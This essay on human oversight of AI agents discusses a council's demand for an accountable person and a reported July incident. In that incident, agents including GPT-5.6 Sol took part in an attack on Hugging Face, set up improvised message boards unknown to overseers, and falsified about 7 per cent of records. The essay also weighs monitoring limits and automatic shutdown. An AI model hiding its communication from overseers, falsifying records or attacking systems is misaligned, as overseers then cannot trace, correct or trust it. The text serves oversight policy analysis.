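The council wants every technical process to end with a person who can decide and must take responsibility. OpenAI came close to meeting this demand, at least formally, because it had people with the authority to stop the tests in July. Their oversight prevented nothing, however, and after the server failure they approved a restart without knowing about the message board.

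Research on human oversight suggests that this is a common problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases, some with a computer's risk score and some without. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. These people had only one score per case to judge, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones.

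*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of such agents. With the usual display, which lists the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This is worrying for the council's proposal, because the person who signs would feel better informed but would not make better decisions.

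These findings may not apply to trained staff who know their field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, judges oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe. It treats human oversight as one of several layers of safety, because oversight "cannot address all risks".

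In the Hugging Face case, the amount of material alone would have been too much for any human supervisor. METR received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, often many millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens. If each record were only that long, reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work.

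The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They saw no case of the model lying to them but could not rule it out. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records, mostly as small experiments. So a responsible person may have to rely on one AI system to learn what another has done, and automation bias can then affect the check as well as the original decision.

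Speed is another difficulty. The agents sent their 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly ten a minute around the clock. Under a new rule at OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At July's average rate, the agents would have exchanged nearly 300 more messages and files by then. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases on its own.

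Automatic shutdown conflicts with the literal wording of the council's demand, because a machine would make the final decision, but it serves the demand's purpose. For tests like these, it is sensible to let software stop the agents and require a person to decide whether they may start again. If the alarm was false, the company loses some hours of work. Unlike the caseworker with her pile of flagged families, the person deciding on a restart also has time and a real choice. Automatic shutdown wouldn't suit every machine, since a ventilator that stops itself can kill the patient.

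The restart in July shows that this person also needs to know what went wrong. The council points out that if liability depends on a human decision, a company may have an incentive to let the machine run by itself so that there is no decision to blame. To avoid this, the law would have to hold the people who chose to run the machine liable.

### What would change people's minds

If agents behave like this with all the usual protections in place, there is less reason to find the council's philosophy reassuring. It would be worse if an agent kept working after people had ordered it to stop, because the July incident gives the least support to that part of Russell's argument. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so the problem probably isn't confined to OpenAI.

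People who fear loss of control should worry less if investigators can trace the behaviour to a particular training choice and remove it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. It also suggests removing parts of that data to see what changes. If the behaviour disappeared and did not return in more capable models, the incident would look like a serious but ordinary engineering fault. If it kept returning in new forms, Russell would have a much stronger case that the problem is building machines to pursue fixed objectives.

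The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured is encouraging, but it needs the same kind of follow-up. A company that runs a hundred times as many agents could have as many incidents as before, so the rate would have to keep falling as use grows.

The most useful evidence on the council's demand for a responsible person would come from real workplaces. Researchers could plant harmful steps in AI agents' work and count how many of them trained supervisors catch in time to prevent damage. If supervisors caught nearly all of these steps, requiring a responsible person would be a serious safeguard even against fast and capable systems. If they missed many but felt sure of their decisions, as in the studies so far, companies would need automatic limits on what agents can do before a person gets involved.
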